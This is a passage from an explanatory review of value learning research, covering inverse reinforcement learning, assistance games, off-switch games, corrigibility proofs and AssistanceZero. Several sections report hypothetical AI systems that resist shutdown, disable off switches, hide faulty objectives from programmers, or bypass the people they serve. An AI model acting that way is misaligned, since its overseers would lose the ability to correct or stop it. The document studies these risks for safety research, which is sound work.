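We can read these results as a case of partial identifiability. Thousands of refusals to blackmail an engineer fit many rules, including a narrow one about engineers and emails. A stated reason eliminates some of those rules. If the dinner guest who left the last apple had said "someone else might want it", we would expect the guest to take the apple when alone.

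But the method also gives up part of IRL's original aim. Abbeel and Ng relied on demonstrations partly because their algorithm couldn't use an objective stated in English. A language model can, so people can now explain what they want, but someone has to know what to explain. The reasons in this training came from a document that Anthropic wrote and from Claude's elaboration of it, rather than being inferred from anyone's choices.

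Showing and explaining also overlap, because fine-tuning on an answer with reasons is still behaviour cloning, with the reasons as part of the demonstration. The better answers may have differed in other ways too, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried a much simpler version. They fine-tuned a small model on maths answers with the final result in a box, then asked it questions that had nothing to do with maths. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training answer also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, the figure was 94.5%. However, a neutral sentence that only said the question came from a larger set of problems raised it to 62.5%, and they can't explain why. The content of the reason had an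 effect, but more than half of the improvement came without it. (The "reason" here was also just a statement of the rule.)

De la Fuente and Conmy's second warning is that later training can undo much of the improvement. They took two versions of a model that other researchers had trained to follow a written philosophy. One had been trained only on example answers, while the other had first been trained on documents about the philosophy. They then trained both on ordinary, harmless questions. At the worst point, the first version had lost 88% of the improvement in its behaviour and the second had lost 39%. They ran this test only once, but the result suggests that training on documents makes the behaviour last longer. Kutasov and colleagues report that their own improvements survived later reinforcement learning, but that was an easier test because the later training also rewarded harmless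 behaviour.

If developers could predict how training a model on one value would affect others, they would rely less on finding unwanted side effects after training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values from Claude's constitution, one at a time, and measured how each changed the model's behaviour on 66 values. As an example of a side effect, they cite evidence that making a model more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

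They then tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were. Comparing written descriptions of the values was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Comparing examples of behaviour that followed or violated each value predicted the effects substantially better, even with the same text-comparison program. The best methods used the model's internal activity when it applied each value in particular cases, and reached a correlation of 0.45.

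This doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who trained on full answers that applied reasons to particular cases, not on short definitions. But it means developers can't tell from a value's definition what else a model will learn along with it. Even the best predictor fell well short of about 0.89, the most a similarity measure could achieve on these data, so developers still have to train the model and test it in situations they didn't train for.

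## Can a highly capable system act safely on inferred values?

A slightly wrong reward does more harm the more options a machine can consider. Suppose an inferred reward correctly scores 999 of every 1,000 plans between 0 and 10, but gives 100 to the remaining one, which would be a disaster. A machine that compares ten random plans and carries out the highest-scoring one has about a 1% chance of causing a disaster. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%, although the reward is equally accurate each time. Scoring a good plan too low does less harm, because the machine just passes over it. A machine that imitated its teacher would carry out a disastrous plan only about as often as the teacher did.

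*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* points out that people value learning systems partly because they find solutions their programmers wouldn't have thought of, but the same ability lets them find loopholes. A system looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease might rent computers to search through possible remedies, or it might fill the world with robotic laboratories that work fast and wreck the biosphere. The language model that raised its score from a frozen classifier by writing longer and longer answers was a mild, easily spotted case. The paper adds that a more capable system could make such faults harder to spot. If it can predict that its programmers would repair a faulty objective, it has an incentive to hide the fault, because its present objective would probably go unmet after the repair.

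### Staying close to the teacher

Christiano considers apprenticeship learning comparatively safe because a system that imitates a person badly may be useless, but is unlikely to end up pursuing a goal hostile to that person. Most approaches to controlling AI have difficulty keeping the system behaving as intended as it becomes more capable. Christiano thinks the difficulty with apprenticeship learning is getting the best performance out of the added capability, since the machine is copying someone who lacks it.

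Christiano's proposed solution is to have the machine imitate a person who has AI assistants. A chess player, for example, might consult one assistant that evaluates moves and another that picks out the key considerations in a position. Each assistant would itself have learned by imitating a person with assistants. He thinks this process could in principle go well beyond human ability while a person stays in control of each step.

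Christiano also sees problems with the scheme. In some areas it would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning with an expensive and unnecessary person in the loop, so a convincing demonstration would have to show that the person added enough to justify the cost. Single steps are also harder to imitate well than complete performances. A classifier that can easily tell a won game from a lost one may be unable to tell a good move from a bad one. He suggests training the machine to justify each move as well as make it, perhaps with a second system that criticises the justification. He offered these ideas as research proposals, without experiments to support them.

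Learning a reward doesn't have the same limit. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that infers the person's preferences from the orders and acts on them can do better than one that simply obeys. The proof assumes the robot has the right model of the person. A safer version of reward learning would keep this advantage without treating the inferred reward as settled.

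### Sharing a reward that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat value learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and has to learn more from what the person does. A household robot playing such a game has no reason to want coffee for itself. Researchers now usually call these *assistance games*.

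In ordinary IRL, the demonstrator acts as though nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person's actions also affect what the robot does later, so the person may do better by teaching it. For example, making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to show a robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ could be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more.

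| The person makes | Reward for that | The robot then makes | Reward for that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A lone expert would make two staples. A robot that assumes it is watching a lone expert would conclude from this only that θ is below 0.5. It would then use the average of that range, 0.25, as its estimate and make far too many staples. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 in the demonstration but gain 4.1 afterwards. In the best pair of strategies, the person does this whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas a lone expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

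They tested the idea on a simulated grid with patches of higher and lower reward. A demonstrator steered the robot for the first half of each run, and the robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The robot always inferred the reward using maximum entropy IRL. The expert demonstrator went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the grid. The teaching demonstrator chose a route whose feature totals were close to those the robot would expect from the true reward, which could mean visiting several good areas. Across 500 settings of the reward, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot had less regret and inferred the reward more accurately after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones.

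The robot learned best when it expected the teacher to be fairly reliable but not perfect. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it expected perfection, many rewards predicted the same route, so the teacher couldn't show which was right. But the teacher was a program designed around the robot's learning algorithm. A person would have to guess how the robot learns, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program both the person and the robot to follow an agreed strategy.

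### Whether to leave the off switch alone

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people turning it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. The robot in the paper has three choices. It can act without asking the person, it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch, or it can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

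Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, for an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6. People make mistakes, however, and each mistake either blocks a good action or allows a bad one. If the person errs with probability e in both cases, waiting is worth

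0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 12 = 6 − 10.8e.

| How often the person errs | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.00 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 3.84 | 1.20 |
| 45% | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person's decision before acting is never worse for a robot than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad, because the robot can learn from the decision which it is. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the person errs more than about 44% of the time.

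The robot's reason to wait weakens as it learns. If it becomes 90% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 7.8, while waiting for a person who errs 20% of the time is worth 6.96. At 99%, the robot should act at once unless the person errs less than about 1.2% of the time. When the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

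Δ = σ²k − |μ|c.

Here k measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting for the person's decision helps when the robot is uncertain and the person's choices track what is good for them. By contrast, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do, and whether the child pressed a big red button would provide almost no information.

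A designer can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose a sensible action to propose. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Hadfield-Menell gave Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Word, as an example of too much deference. Clippy always asked whether users wanted help and went away when they said no, and people found it unbearable.

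The game also makes the off switch the robot's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act. A highly capable system would probably have many other sources.

### When the machine has information the person lacks

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person if each sees something the other doesn't. In the paper's example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the person's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the person knows which version is running. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running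 the code is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by saying yes on the new system and no on the old one, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Running old code without asking, and asking only about new code, can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. By acting on its own when the risk is small, the assistant also makes its question more informative, because the person knows that any code it asks about is new.

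Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the person already knows. If the person's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can even make the best strategy less deferential, and so can letting them exchange short messages. If the assistant could tell the person everything it saw, the person could safely make every decision, which would raise the average in the file example to 2. But a very capable system may know far more than it could explain to anyone in the time available.

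In all these examples, the machine is right to bypass the person for their own good because its model is correct, but a machine with a wrong model would use the same reasoning.

### Uncertain about the wrong things

Suppose a car can choose between routes that take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and its model's only feature is travel time. Its owner orders the 30-minute route because it runs along the coast. If the owner disliked travel time, the 20-minute route would be best, and if the owner liked it, the 40-minute route would be. Whatever weight the car puts on time, the 30-minute route is never the single best choice, so a car that maximises its inferred reward has no reason to obey. Even great uncertainty about that weight doesn't help, because the model has no feature for the view.

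Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features. A robot whose model lacked some of the features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary, but still did better than the blindly obedient one. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

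They also propose a test for missing features. A robot that picks the weights under which the person's orders are most likely should agree with almost any order if it learns from that order alone, because some set of weights nearly always makes that order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys every order during a trial period and checks how often it would have agreed if it had learned from only that order. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably missing features, and it continues to obey. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

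Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the test catches only some mistakes. Suppose a robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the person orders the good one, the robot predicts the order perfectly, so it passes the test. Afterwards it performs the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore orders to shut down.

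Carey's main example is a programming error. A robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one robot in ten, someone has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot scores the risky option at 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so this robot takes the risky option whatever the person orders. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the robot expects shutting down to be worth less. Across all robots, the error leads to an outcome of −50 in 5% of cases. Even if every other case scored the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

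If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the person can order the safe option and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the command works if it can. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, and finds that a large reward makes even a correct robot shut itself down. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have received works if the robot loses slightly by avoiding the button, and fails if it gains slightly.

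*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether such a robot should treat a shutdown command as evidence about its reward. Milli and colleagues think a robot with good evidence should be able to overrule a mistaken order. Carey thinks an off switch should work when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the robot's model being right. He proposes a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, and a system with a slight incentive to keep the module in place even if the rest of the code contains serious errors. He thinks this could fit within an assistance game but doesn't design such a game.

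The two sides disagree less in practice than in theory. Milli and colleagues say robots should err on the side of obedience for now. In the 2018 interview, Hadfield-Menell said wanting an off switch has less to do with how an ideal robot would behave than with designers almost never managing to list everything people care about. A robot that knows only some of those things should put listening to people ahead of its own estimates.

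*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports Carey's doubts with a more general theorem. *Corrigible* systems let people correct them or turn them off, and in 2015 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and elsewhere listed five requirements for such systems. The theorem covers a class of tasks in which the agent's options include shutting down and tampering with its own reward. It shows that no single reward function makes an agent that maximises it meet all five requirements across the whole class. The paper instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. Designers would have to specify those safety rewards themselves, so they would again be writing part of the objective by hand.

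### Treating actions as messages

A machine can also be impossible to correct because it interprets a person's corrections too literally. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Once two blocks are in place, the first shape needs a block at the side next, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape, but the robot initially assigns a 75% probability to the person wanting the second.

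If the person puts a block on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the second shape. If the person puts it at the side, a robot that assumes it is watching a lone expert expects that someone who wanted the first shape would always put it there, and that someone who wanted the second would do so half the time. The probability of the first shape therefore rises from 25% to only 40%, and the robot puts the last block on top, completing the wrong shape. The person cannot prevent this with that one block. The same happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, even if it assumes that the person never makes mistakes.

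Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's own robot assumes that people choose their actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would put the block on top, because that leaves less doubt, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies in games where one action can reveal what the person wants.

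Earlier critics worried that such a robot depends too much on people trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, whether or not they are trying to teach it. This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because someone who wanted the second shape and casually started at the side would now get the first. But that person could have avoided the mistake by starting at the top, whereas the other robot gave the person who wanted the first shape no way to get it.

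### From two shapes to 10^400 houses

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400. A player in the video game Minecraft builds a house from a blueprint, and an AI assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. Each correct change to the blocks adds 1 to both players' reward, and each incorrect change subtracts 1.

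A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best version built only 7% of the house. One change the researchers tried was rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

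AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. A search procedure like those in chess and Go programs then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. After each round of play, training improves the predictions and the choice of actions.

The assistant also needs a simulated person to practise with. Programs designed to build as efficiently as possible were poor models of people and built much faster than real people. Programs that imitated five real players, recorded over 18 sessions, predicted individual actions well but finished less of each house than people did, because small errors accumulated. Combining imitation with planning gave the best results.

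Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with one that had learned first from simulated players building alone and then from recordings of an expert human helper, much as developers fine-tune language models on written answers. The figures are averages for houses that were built with the simulated player and weren't in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
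|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Fine-tuned on an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when building alone. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

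This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals, but all the goals were of one kind. The assistant had practised on thousands of simulated games with houses from the same collection, where the program knew the blueprint and could score every block. We have no such blueprint for human values. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a similar way to train language models. One model would play a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and little to gain from fooling the user, because the judge knows the real task. But the assistant would still be maximising the judge's opinion, including any flaws in it.

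Theoretical results for the general case are less encouraging. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which only the person sees the preference in each round. With just ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 pairs of strategies. Their algorithms run in a reasonable time and, over many rounds, achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

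The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, and particular games may be much easier. But it rests on generous assumptions. The person must also follow an algorithm, and the assistant learns the true reward of each round once it is over, although a value learner usually can't observe the true reward. The person's preferences may change over time, but not in response to the assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning when later preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant influenced what the person wanted.

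### Learning everything, or learning enough

*Ambitious value learning* aims to infer a utility function that captures all of a person's or humanity's values, accurately enough for a powerful machine to maximise it. The machine may seek out any error that remains in that function, as in the example of the 5,000 plans. *Narrow value learning* aims to learn what people want in a particular task or setting, which leaves room for them to notice and correct errors, provided the machine lets them.

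Rohin Shah worked on learning people's biases together with their rewards because he thought ambitious value learning was the only option, and that it was hard but not hopeless. By the time he published the results in 2019, he was no longer very optimistic about it. He had come to doubt that anyone would need to infer all human values perfectly, with no uncertainties or edge cases, and then optimise them as far as possible. He preferred systems that start with an adequate understanding of people's preferences and keep learning while acting on those already learned. The impossibility theorem about biases and values wasn't why he changed his mind, since he still expected it to matter only in theory. He acknowledged that a few others were still optimistic about the ambitious approach, and thought his work might help if they were right.

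A household robot of the kind Shah prefers would have to be roughly right about coffee, recognise when a request went beyond what it had learned, and let its owner overrule it. It wouldn't have to know how its owner would weigh political freedom against material security. But the owner's ability to overrule it can't depend only on the robot's uncertainty, because that uncertainty shrinks as the robot learns, and the robot may never have been uncertain about the thing it got wrong. Shah thought the main open question was whether adequate value learning would work in practice.
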